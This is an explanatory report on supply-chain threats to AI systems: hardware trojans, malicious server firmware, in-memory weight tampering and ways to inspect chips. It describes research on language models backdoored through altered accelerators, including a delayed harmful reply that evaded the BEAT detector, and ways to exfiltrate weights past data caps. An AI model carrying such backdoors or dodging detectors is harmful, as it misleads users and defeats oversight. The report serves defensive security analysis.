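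Compression creates a similar problem in software. Smith and Ingram describe attacks in which a model's hidden behaviour appears only after someone stores its weights less precisely to save memory. A company that tests only the full-precision model would miss this behaviour in the compressed version it deploys. Similarly, testing a model on trusted hardware does not show how it will behave on hardware from an untrusted supplier.

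### Language models on an altered accelerator

A language model is harder to control than an image classifier, because raising one score can't produce a whole coherent reply. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, extended HAMLOCK to deal with this. They assume a customer sends its trained model to a supplier, who secretly alters both the model and the custom accelerator delivered with it.

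When the cue appears, the accelerator detects a pattern in a few of the model's internal numbers and overwrites a few others with unusual values. The attacker has edited the model's weights so that these values trigger the hidden behaviour. The model itself then writes the reply, tailored to the user's question. The unusual values never occur on unaltered hardware, so the model usually behaves normally there.

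The researchers tried to make models refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, or express dislike of whatever topic the user raised. For prompts containing the cue, the table gives the percentage that produced each behaviour, first with the altered hardware and then without it.

| Model | Weights | Refuses harmless requests | Complies with harmful requests | Expresses dislike of the topic |
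|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | Not tested | Not tested | 93.7 / 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 billion | 99.9 / 3.3 | 82.4 / 3.1 | 96.7 / 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.7 billion | 99.7 / 9.4 | 82.0 / 0.0 | 90.1 / 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16 billion | 93.0 / 2.8 | 69.2 / 13.2 | 89.3 / 1.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 91.5 / 1.3 | 78.2 / 10.1 | 96.0 / 1.3 |

Some of the cases without altered hardware are ordinary behaviour, since an unedited model also refuses some harmless requests and complies with some harmful ones. The least reliable attack, making a model break its safety rules, still worked at least two-thirds of the time.

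The cue can also come from the model's own output, where a filter that checks only what users type would miss it. In another experiment, the attack began when the model wrote a certain word, and it made two models refuse harmless requests more than 99% of the time.

Tests of the edited models alone mostly missed the attacks, for the same reason as with HAMLOCK. One test of the model and accelerator together, BEAT, did better. It checks whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, and it caught more than 90% of the attacks when the harmful reply started immediately. When the attacker delayed the harmful reply by 32 tokens, so that the answer began like a normal refusal, BEAT caught between 5% and 12%.

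The evidence for the hardware is much weaker than the evidence for the models. Amgain and colleagues put their trojan into an open-source demonstration design for an FPGA, which runs a language model with about 260,000 weights; Llama-2-7B is about 26,000 times as large. In simulation, the circuit overwrote the right numbers, but the researchers say this does not show that the attack produced the intended replies. The success rates in the table therefore measure how the edited models respond to the unusual values when they are not running on an altered chip.

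The altered design used four more logic blocks than the original's nearly 233,000, and six more one-bit memory cells. Its estimated power use rose by 0.07%. The design software arranges the circuit slightly differently each time, so these net changes are not an exact measure of the trojan's size, but they suggest it is very small.

### Would these attacks work in a data centre?

No one seems to have publicly demonstrated a trojan in a fabricated AI accelerator. The studies differ in how close they came to doing so, and in what the attacker must do with the victim's model.

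| Study | What the attacker does with the model | How the researchers tested the altered circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No AI model involved | Fabricated chip with a simple processor |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Copies it and programs the trojan to match | Commercial accelerator design on an FPGA |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Nothing | FPGA board running the target networks |
| Heidary and Joardar | Nothing | Simulation of multipliers |
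| Amgain and colleagues, image models | Alters its weights | Estimates from design software |
| Amgain and colleagues, language models | Alters its weights | Simulation of a small demonstration design |

A trojan would be easier to hide in a data-centre accelerator than in the small chips that most of these researchers studied. HAMLOCK's larger circuit takes up about 100 square micrometres, or one part in eight million of an 800-square-millimetre chip, which is roughly the size of a large accelerator. Even a thousand copies, one for each of a thousand calculating units, would take up about one part in 8,000.

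A2 worked in real chips, so manufacturing is not the main obstacle either. But Yang and colleagues attacked a processor whose design is public, which makes it easier to find the right wires. Someone at a factory who wanted to do the same to an Nvidia or Google accelerator would, unlike a member of the design team, have to work out how a much larger, secret circuit functions.

The attacks that produce chosen answers are much harder to transfer from small devices to data centres. In a small device built for one model, each calculation may always happen in the same place, so the attacker knows where to put the trojan. In a data centre, software divides a large model among many accelerators, and engineers often change the division. Amgain and colleagues reply that an attacker could use the software to direct the right calculations to the altered parts of the chip. This assumes that the hardware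 supplier also controls that software, which is less likely at a leading AI company that writes much of its own.

Getting access to the weights is even harder. A company that trains its own model and loads it onto purchased accelerators has no reason to let the chip supplier edit it, so the attacker would need an accomplice inside the company or a way into its network. Someone who can edit the weights could also plant an ordinary backdoor, without waiting more than a year for an altered chip. The altered chip is worth using only if the company scans its models well enough to find ordinary backdoors. The split attack is a more immediate danger to a maker of cars, cameras or weapons that pays an outside supplier to fit a model to a custom chip.

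Sabotage that requires no knowledge of the model is more likely to work in a data centre, because every accelerator has multipliers and every chip can fail. The ageing attack is the best example, but its numbers may not apply to leading accelerators, which are made with much finer processes than 22 nanometres. An owner that replaces its chips every few years might also retire them before the worst damage occurs. These experiments tested finished models, so they don't show how hidden errors would affect training a new one.

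The ageing attack would also harm every buyer of the altered accelerator, possibly including companies in the saboteur's own country. Limiting the harm to one victim would require a trigger, which would add circuitry, and the attack is hard to find largely because it adds none.

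## What could altered firmware or added components do in an AI server?

An attacker can control an AI server by changing its firmware rather than the circuits of its chips. Most parts of a server run firmware, and anyone who can replace a part's firmware controls that part. Firmware sits in rewritable memory, so an attacker can change it in a factory, a warehouse or a data centre, or over a network if the part has a security flaw. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, points out that one AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware.

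| Part | Normal job | What malicious firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators control the server remotely | Restart the server, choose what it boots, watch its screen, install other firmware, sometimes read its memory |
| Start-up firmware (BIOS or UEFI) | Prepares the processor and loads the operating system | Alter the operating system as it loads, turn off security settings |
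| Accelerator firmware | Starts the accelerator and manages its memory, speed and power | Read or change weights, corrupt results, slow the chip |
| Network card | Moves data between servers | Copy, redirect or corrupt unencrypted traffic |
| Storage controller | Reads and writes the drives | Return altered files, keep data the owner has deleted |
| Power controllers | Supply and regulate electricity | Shut the server down or damage its parts |

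Encryption limits some of these attacks. A malicious drive can corrupt an encrypted weight file but can't read it. However, to speed up transfers, network cards and some other devices can read and write the server's main memory without going through the processor. The owner can confine each device to its own region of memory if the start-up firmware has set up that protection correctly.

### A second computer on the board

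The BMC gives an attacker the widest reach. HD Moore of runZero, a company that helps organisations find vulnerable devices on their networks, calls it "an always-on server attached to your server" in *Lights Out*, a set of conference slides (Moore, 2026). A BMC has its own processor, memory, operating system and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server has electricity, before the main processor runs anything, and keeps running after the server shuts down. With one login, an administrator can see the server's screen, use its keyboard, turn it on or off, and start it from a disk image they supply.

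An attacker with the same login can start the server with his own operating system and read any unencrypted data on its drives. The owner may notice the restart but take it for a routine failure. Some BMCs can also read main memory while the server is running, which the server's operating system can't detect. In 2019 researchers used the BMC of an HPE server to recover encryption keys from the memory of a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. Moore found that taking over the BMC is usually easier than getting from it into the main computer, partly because the server's settings can block that step.

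A BMC often has its own network connection, so a thief could also send weights through it to get around a cap on data leaving through the server's main connection. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the flaws Moore found may let attackers cross barriers between networks. On some servers, the BMC shares a single port with the main computer, and on some models a command can switch the BMC to the shared port. A company may therefore wrongly believe that all its BMCs are on a separate network.

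A saboteur could use the BMC to slow a server, which is subtler than switching it off. Moore found that firmware from six vendors lists ordinary user accounts as allowed to run commands that change the processor's power limit or slow its memory, but cautions that a device may enforce stricter rules than its firmware lists. Accelerators that train a model together have to wait for the slowest one, so slowing a few servers can delay all of them.

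Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's drives doesn't remove malicious BMC firmware, because the firmware is stored on a separate chip. A firmware update should overwrite the malicious version, but the BMC often installs its own updates and reports which version it is running, so malicious firmware can skip the installation and still report the new version number.

iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE servers in 2021, did exactly this. It erased the servers' drives on command, and according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, it remained after administrators had reinstalled the operating system and replaced the drives. The attackers had used a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed four years earlier, but the owners had never installed the fix. To be sure of removing such an implant, an owner has to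 rewrite the chip with external equipment or replace the board.

An attacker can sometimes reach a BMC without using the management network. Someone who already controls the server's operating system can often send the BMC commands without a password. Parts inside the server offer another route. The BMC requests information from network cards, power supplies and accelerators about themselves, and Moore found that it doesn't verify the source of the replies. A counterfeit or second-hand part could send a malformed reply that exploits a bug in the BMC's firmware. An added component can therefore be quite simple, because it only has to compromise the BMC, which already has the capabilities the attacker wants.

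### From a harmless test to real attacks

Some cloud companies rent out whole servers, so the same machine passes from one customer to the next. In 2019 Eclypsium tested whether a customer could leave altered firmware behind. It rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, the change was still there. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne, and IBM responded by rewriting the firmware between customers. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* argues that companies renting out AI servers now face the same problem, because their customers often want a whole machine for speed.

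In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a more serious flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker who could reach the BMC over a network could take control of it without a password by sending a specially written web request. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers were using it (Goodin, 2025, *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*). Moore notes that it was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA didn't name the attackers or the victims, so the listing doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw against an AI company.

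The first listing came surprisingly late, 12 years after security researchers began warning about BMCs in 2013. An Eclypsium researcher suggested that the flaw is easy to use but the BMC is hard to reach, because organisations with many servers usually guard their management networks. Earlier attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since ordinary security software runs on the main operating system and can't inspect the BMC.

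### What runZero found in 2026

In August 2026 Moore disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and other makers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that about 86,000 BMCs were exposed to the internet and that 54% of them had at least one of the flaws. Of more than 120,000 BMCs inside corporate networks, 29% had a critical flaw. Moore's slides put the number exposed to the internet between 82,000 and 84,000.

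According to estimates in the slides, attackers without a password could already take over about 2% of the management devices on the internet with little effort, and the new flaws raise this to 23%. Inside corporate networks, the share rises from 8% to 29%. But most of the 123 problems that Moore confirmed, many of them minor, are useful only to someone who has already logged in. Attackers can use four combinations of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, without logging in.

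Some of the weaknesses are much older. IPMI, the usual standard for managing servers, requires a BMC to send a value calculated from an account's password before the person logging in has proved their identity. An attacker can test guesses against that value on his own computer, without causing any failed logins. No patch can fix this, because the standard requires it, so owners have to turn IPMI off. In July, Plumb (2026) reported in *A 13-year-old flaw* that another team had found more than 36,000 exposed BMCs with an IPMI flaw of the same age.

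These surveys cover servers of all kinds. A leading AI company probably keeps its BMCs off the internet, so the corporate figures are a better guide to its risk and to what an intruder or a dishonest technician could do once inside. AI hardware is also at risk. Moore tested BlueField-3, an Nvidia network processor found in AI clusters, and says that Nvidia and some of the largest cloud companies use OpenBMC, a free BMC operating system. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports that in September runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how its own researchers found 18 flaws in data-centre BMC firmware and wrote nine working attacks.

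Finding these flaws is also becoming easier. Moore used language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, processing 38 billion tokens in about a month. An intelligence service could do the same and keep the results to itself.

Moore and runZero recommend putting BMCs on a separate, closely monitored network, turning off IPMI and giving each BMC its own password. These steps make it much harder for an outsider to get in. They are less effective against an implant already in the server when it arrives, although good isolation makes it hard for the implant to receive commands or send data out.

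### Changing a model while it runs

When a company starts a model, software copies the weights from a file into the accelerators' memory. An attacker who alters the copy in memory changes the model's behaviour, but checking the file won't reveal the change. Reloading the model erases the change and much of the evidence.

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated this kind of attack by altering the weights of a model running on an Nvidia platform, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). The altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another demonstration, it advised someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. It also warned that states could use the method against particular people or organisations.

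The same news report says that the researchers changed the weights remotely, but it doesn't name the model or say how much control over the server they had to begin with. The starting access matters a great deal because an attacker with full control of the host machine, meaning the server's operating system and drivers, could already read users' questions, rewrite the answers or replace the whole model. Altering the weights in memory is mainly a way to do such things quietly. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, writes that the host machine is the easiest target.

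The attack in the study changes a model's weights, which are data, so it doesn't require anyone to alter a chip or add a component. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, nevertheless presented the study as a hack of AI hardware. An attacker could get the necessary access through malicious firmware or ordinary hacking, which makes the attack more practical than building a trojan into an accelerator.

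Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it profits if companies worry about this. Nvidia, which was promoting a new security platform, responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. The two companies also have ties. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that Nvidia was a partner in the demonstration, and Eclypsium had earlier joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, which is better evidence than either company's assurances.

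Nvidia's reply is partly right. Memory protection can stop a malicious network card or BMC from writing to memory it shouldn't. It helps less if the attacker controls the operating system, because the operating system has to be able to load weights into the accelerator. The exception is if the company also uses confidential computing, which is meant to keep the host from accessing the accelerator's memory.

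The attack would also be harder to use against a large AI service than against a single server, because a large service runs many copies of a model. If an attacker altered one copy out of 500, and the service spread questions evenly, about 0.2% of answers would come from the altered copy. The attacker would have to alter many more copies or find out which one the victim was using. The company could look for changes by regularly recalculating the fingerprint of the weights in memory, though malicious accelerator firmware could return the original values whenever software read the weights.

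Ruining a model is easier. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed that changing one bit in an accelerator's memory could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Their attack, GPUHammer, reads certain parts of the memory so rapidly that nearby bits flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. One bit can do so much damage because it can change a weight's exponent, the power of two by which the rest of the number is multiplied. A common 16-bit format stores the exponent in five bits, and the computer subtracts 15 from the stored value. A weight of 0.5 has a stored value of 14, which gives 2 to the power of −1. If the highest exponent bit flips, the 14 becomes 30 and the weight becomes 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768, which can swamp everything the other weights contribute.

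GPUHammer worked on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card whose memory differs from the stacked memory in leading data-centre accelerators. Nvidia recommends turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but can slow the card. Neither GPUHammer nor Eclypsium's demonstration is evidence that anyone has tampered with a model in commercial use.

### Listening between the processor and the accelerator

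A thief can also copy a model as it is loaded into the accelerator. The server's main processor usually sends the weights across the circuit board, followed by commands specifying which calculations to perform and in what order. If this traffic is unencrypted, someone who records all of it has the weights and enough information to work out the model's architecture.

In *Hermes Attack* (2021), Zhu and colleagues used equipment to record the traffic between a computer and its graphics card, then rebuilt complete image-recognition networks from it that were as accurate as the originals. Much of their work went into decoding the recording, which mixed data and commands in Nvidia's undocumented format. They didn't have to break into the computer's software, but they did need physical access to the machine. A spy could get that access during assembly, shipping or repair and add an interposer to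 the connection.

Doing the same to a leading language model would be much harder. Suppose a 2-terabyte model is spread evenly across 16 accelerators. An interposer on one connection could capture only a sixteenth of the weights, or 125 gigabytes, so the thief would need one on every connection. The weights usually cross these connections only when the model loads, at a speed that would make recording them hard for a small hidden device. The thief would then have to send the recording out past any data cap or have someone collect the devices. Users' questions and the model's answers are much smaller, so they are easier to intercept.

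Current products can encrypt this link. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators have offered confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the processor and the accelerator agree on keys and encrypt the data they exchange, so a device between them captures only scrambled data. In a May 2024 post that Eclypsium quotes, OpenAI wrote that early versions of confidential computing for GPUs were "just hitting the market". Techverda's *Nvidia's Rubin* describes the newer Vera Rubin system as extending encryption to a whole rack of accelerators.

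But operators have to turn the protection on, and older accelerators may not support it. Encrypting the link also doesn't stop malicious firmware at either end from reading the data once it is decrypted. Researchers have defeated confidential computing itself by placing interposers on a server's memory.

### Mistake or backdoor?

Nothing in the record suggests that anyone planted the flaws that Moore or Eclypsium found. Firmware is complicated, manufacturers often reuse old code, and few outsiders inspect it. Moore found the same kind of missing security check in three separate codebases, most likely because it is an easy mistake to make. In each, the BMC accepted unprotected messages even after a protected session had been set up with the user.

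For the same reason, a planted flaw can pass as a mistake. A dishonest programmer at a firmware supplier can leave out a check instead of adding a secret program that contacts a foreign server, like the implants in ZBT's routers. If someone finds the hole, it will look like thousands of others. The company will publish a fix, and the programmer can say he was careless. If one of Moore's 123 problems were deliberate, the list wouldn't show which one.

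Other warning signs are just as ambiguous. Moore found passwords and encryption keys written permanently into firmware, including an undocumented one that gave full remote control. A spy might install such a key, but so might an engineer who wanted to test or repair the product easily. Flaws also return after repairs. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* links the 2025 MegaRAC flaw to a similar one from 2023, and according to Ars Technica, the security company Binarly found worse problems in Supermicro's firmware after Supermicro had patched an earlier flaw. Incomplete repairs are common, but they would also help someone who wanted to keep access to a server.

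Even a deliberate feature, such as ZBT's supposed support tool, can be hard to classify as malicious or legitimate. In slides for a second conference, Moore calls remote-management devices "the official backdoors for important systems" because they are meant to let someone control a server remotely. Whether such access is malicious depends on who uses it and whether the owner agreed, which may not be clear from the code.

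Tampering can be easier to detect from the record of a change than from the code itself. In 2003 someone slipped two lines into a copy of the source code of the Linux operating system. The lines looked like a routine check for invalid input but had one equals sign where a programmer would normally have typed two. They would have given an attacker an administrator's powers. Developers became suspicious because the main archive had no record of the change. They would not have had that clue if a trusted employee had submitted the lines in the normal way.

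An AI company has to repair a dangerous flaw whether or not someone planted it. A patch may be enough if the flaw was an honest mistake, but if it was sabotage, the company also has to worry about everything else the same person worked on, and its government may want to punish the state responsible.

A serious drawback of a planted flaw is that criminals, rival states and researchers such as Moore can find it too, and the manufacturer may then fix it before the spy has used it. The spy can reduce this risk by making the flaw usable only with a secret key that he alone holds, but a flaw that requires a key is much harder to explain as a mistake.

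## Can hidden changes in a chip be found?

A server's owner can rewrite firmware they distrust but not the circuits of a finished chip, so engineers have to find hidden changes by examining the design or the chip itself. They can find many such changes in small chips made with older processes, but nobody has publicly done this for a whole data-centre accelerator.

| Method | What it compares | Leaves the chip usable? | Main weakness |
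|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The design with its intended behaviour | Yes, no chip exists yet | Changes made at the factory |
| Functional testing | The chip's answers with the expected ones | Yes | Rare triggers |
| Power and timing fingerprints | Physical measurements with those of a trusted chip | Yes | Very small changes |
| Electron-microscope imaging | The printed circuit with the design file | No | Parts that look alike, chips nobody sampled |
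| X-ray imaging | The wiring with the design file | In principle | Far too slow at high resolution |

### Reviewing the design

Besides simulating a circuit, reviewers can read the code that describes it and prove that the circuit has certain properties, such as that no ordinary program can read an encryption key. Software then turns the code into logic gates, and reviewers can prove that the gates do what the code describes, which exposes a change made by a malicious design tool. But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify.

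Researchers are now using AI to speed up this work. In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first faced a shortage of examples, so they used GPT-4.1 to insert trojans into about 4,000 clean designs, producing more than 17,000 altered versions. Their detector, based on a language model trained on hardware code, achieved an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. This score combines the share of trojans a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

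That result is less impressive than it sounds. Each design was a single module, whereas an accelerator has thousands, and the detector may have learned to recognise patterns specific to GPT-4.1's output rather than malicious circuits in general. About four-fifths of the designs contained a trojan, so a detector could score 0.99 while wrongly flagging 4% of the clean ones. At that rate, a chip with 10,000 clean modules would produce 400 false alarms.

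In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to examine one block of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The agents listed what needed protection, identified a possible attack and wrote tests for it. In simulation, the block forwarded 30 of 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and the last request went to an unused address. The researchers found a missing check, not a trojan, and a finished product may perform that check elsewhere. They conclude that engineers must confirm an AI's findings with simulation and formal proof.

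Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4.1, so these tools will probably get better quickly. Attackers are improving too. The trojan that Amgain and colleagues designed for language-model accelerators evaded the design-level detectors they tried, though they did no physical tests.

Even a perfect design review can't reveal a trojan added at the factory. In *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024), Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida says that whatever designers do early on, they still have to check the layout and the finished chip.

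### Why testing is not enough

Manufacturers run test inputs through every chip and compare the outputs with those the design should produce. This works well for accidental defects, because a broken wire usually spoils many ordinary calculations. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues write in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that such tests do little to reveal an extra function that rarely operates.

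Suppose a trojan activates only when 64 wires carry one particular pattern of 0s and 1s. The wires can carry 2 to the power of 64 patterns, or about 18 billion billion. A trillion random inputs have about a 1 in 18 million chance of including the right one. Trying every pattern at a billion per second would take 585 years.

Testing rules out short triggers. A trillion random inputs would set off a 32-bit trigger about 230 times. The attacker therefore has to use a longer trigger, which takes more circuitry. But going from 64 to 128 bits only roughly doubles the trigger's size, while it multiplies the tester's work by 18 billion billion.

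Testers are more likely to trigger a trojan if they choose inputs that produce unusual values inside the chip. This helps less when the trigger depends on a long sequence of events, as with a counter or the slowly charging circuit in A2, the trojan that Yang and colleagues built. Testers may also miss a trojan that they do trigger, because one that leaks a key or gives a program extra privileges can leave every answer correct.

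### Power and timing fingerprints

An inspector can detect a trojan before it activates. Its transistors use a little electricity even while it is inactive, and connecting them to an existing wire slightly slows the signals on that wire. The inspector can measure a chip's power use, delays or electromagnetic emissions and compare them with those of a golden chip, one known to be unaltered. The measurements don't damage the chip, so a company could check every chip it buys.

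Hidden changes are hard to find because the differences are tiny. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the usual detection limit at trojans between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 of the size of the design. The larger circuit in HAMLOCK, the split backdoor for image classifiers, would take up about 1/8,000,000 of a large accelerator, which is at least 800 times below that limit. Knechtel and colleagues add that chips from the same factory vary naturally, and that this variation hides more changes in chips made with advanced processes.

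An inspector can get closer to the limit by running one region of the chip while the rest is idle. In a region a thousandth the size of the chip, the same trojan makes up one part in 8,000. But the inspector would have to repeat this for every region, and the idle parts still add electrical noise.

### Finding something to compare with

A golden chip, one known to be unaltered, is hard to get. Knechtel and colleagues point out that if a company suspects the factory, it can't trust any chip made there. The company can compare the chips with each other, which may reveal a few that differ from the rest but not a change that the factory made to all of them.

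A better approach is to measure several chips, then take them apart and compare their circuits with the design file. If the circuits match, the measurements from those chips can serve as the reference for the rest. The design file itself has to be trusted, so this method will not detect a trojan that an insider put into the design.

Most AI companies don't have the design files for the chips they use. Google designs its own TPUs, so it can compare the finished chips with its own files. A company that buys Nvidia's accelerators can photograph every transistor and still not know which ones belong there. It has to either persuade Nvidia to share its most valuable secrets or trust Nvidia to do the inspection.

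### Photographing the circuit

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well an inspector with a chip's design files can find small changes to the chip. They used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research, each made with a different generation of manufacturing process. Generations are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes that produce finer features.

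The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files. He made ten changes at random positions in each chip's file. In some places, the chip then had a logic cell (a small group of transistors that performs a simple operation) that was missing from the file, and in others it had a different cell from the one in the file. His colleagues, who did not know where the changes were, ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip. They photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used a program to compare the pictures with the files.

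| Process | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the newest chip. The program also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. Debris or dust obscured 161 cells, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers expressed "cautious optimism" and expected cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning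 to help.

The experiment is good evidence that microscopes can find small changes without a golden chip or any knowledge of the trigger. But Moos chose his changes at random, and a real attacker would choose the ones hardest to see.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reused the same pictures to find out what such an attacker could do. They concentrated on vias, the tiny vertical contacts that appear as bright spots. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell, which removed most of the noise and let them measure how similar two types are.

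Their method caught all of the original changes, including the three that the earlier program had missed, and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips. But it also exposed a worse problem. In the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of vias. The 40- and 90-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. The two cells in a pair usually do opposite things. For example, a buffer passes on a signal unchanged, while an inverter changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0.

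Dorschel and colleagues then used these pairs to design a trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre one, gave every program full privileges without moving any wires. They made the change in the design files and did not manufacture the chip. The trojan has no trigger, so a test that tried to access protected memory would reveal it. Hiding it from such a test would take many more swaps.

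Sharper images of the same kind won't distinguish cells whose contacts are in the same places. Microscope techniques that show how the silicon was chemically treated might, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive. Prevention is much cheaper. A designer can identify the lookalike pairs in advance and avoid using them, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to make the chip only slightly larger or slower. The 28-nanometre chip had the most lookalikes, but four chips are too few to show that newer processes always have more.

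### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through a chip's layers, so an inspector may not need to destroy the chip to see inside it. The sharpest method, ptychography, scans the chip with an X-ray beam whose waves are in step and records how the chip scatters it at many overlapping spots. A computer then reconstructs the chip's structure from the scattering patterns.

*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes how their team scanned a 16-nanometre chip this way. The team made a small change to the design file for the lowest layer of wiring, and the change was obvious when they compared the file with the scan. Levi and Aeppli predicted that as the technique spreads, no flaw, failure or malicious change in a chip will stay hidden.

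Their scan times show how far off that is. A coarse scan of a square 0.3 millimetres wide, at a resolution of 500 nanometres, took 30 hours. A scan at 19 nanometres took 60 hours for a piece 0.04 millimetres wide. At the second rate, scanning an accelerator chip of 800 square millimetres would take more than 3,000 years. Levi and Aeppli think better X-ray sources and optics could one day provide 10,000 times as much X-ray light. If scanning sped up by the same factor, each chip would still take several months.

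The resolution of X-ray imaging has improved faster than its speed. In 2024 researchers produced images of a 7-nanometre commercial chip with a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. But Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains that they first cut out a sample less than 5 thousandths of a millimetre wide. The scan took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), who are members of the same team, accept in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are still too slow to inspect chips on a large scale.

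These scans also need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, built a laboratory version at the US standards agency NIST. It scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, while the previous detector took 240. However, the chip was made with a process more than 20 years old, and the researchers first had to thin it to a few thousandths of a millimetre. They say the industry has no great option for quick, non-destructive imaging in its own laboratories at resolutions below 500 nanometres.

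### From one square millimetre to an accelerator

Electron microscopes are faster than X-rays but still slow for a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to image a little under one square millimetre at 28 nanometres. At that rate, a chip of 800 square millimetres would take one microscope more than three years, or a hundred microscopes about two weeks. Leading accelerators would take longer because their much finer features require more magnification and therefore more pictures, and Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large processor chips.

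Larger chips also produce more false alarms. The 28-nanometre chip produced one for about every 4,000 cells. At the same rate, an accelerator with 10 billion cells would produce 2.5 million, far too many to check by eye. Better software would reduce the number, but *SAMSEM* (2026), which trained an AI model to trace wires in pictures of 14 chips, warns that dust and mistakes in removing layers can hide important connections even from advanced software.

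The stacked memory beside the processor adds much more work, because an inspector would have to separate the several thin chips in each stack and obtain design files from the memory maker as well. X-raying the intact package is quicker and might reveal an added chip, but it could not reveal a changed transistor. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) describes how dense solder bumps distort the image and how the finest wires between the chips are hard to resolve.

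Published research may understate what is possible, because intelligence agencies and chip makers have better equipment than universities and don't publish their results. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from chips and found a widening gap between academic work and modern chip manufacturing. They could reproduce the main results of only seven, usually because the researchers had not released the necessary data. An AI company therefore can't simply take a proven method from the literature to inspect its accelerators.

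### How many chips to destroy

Because microscope inspection ruins the chip, a company can inspect only a sample. If a fraction p of the chips are altered and the company inspects n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that inspection detects every altered chip in the sample.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one by destroying 300 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance |
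|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

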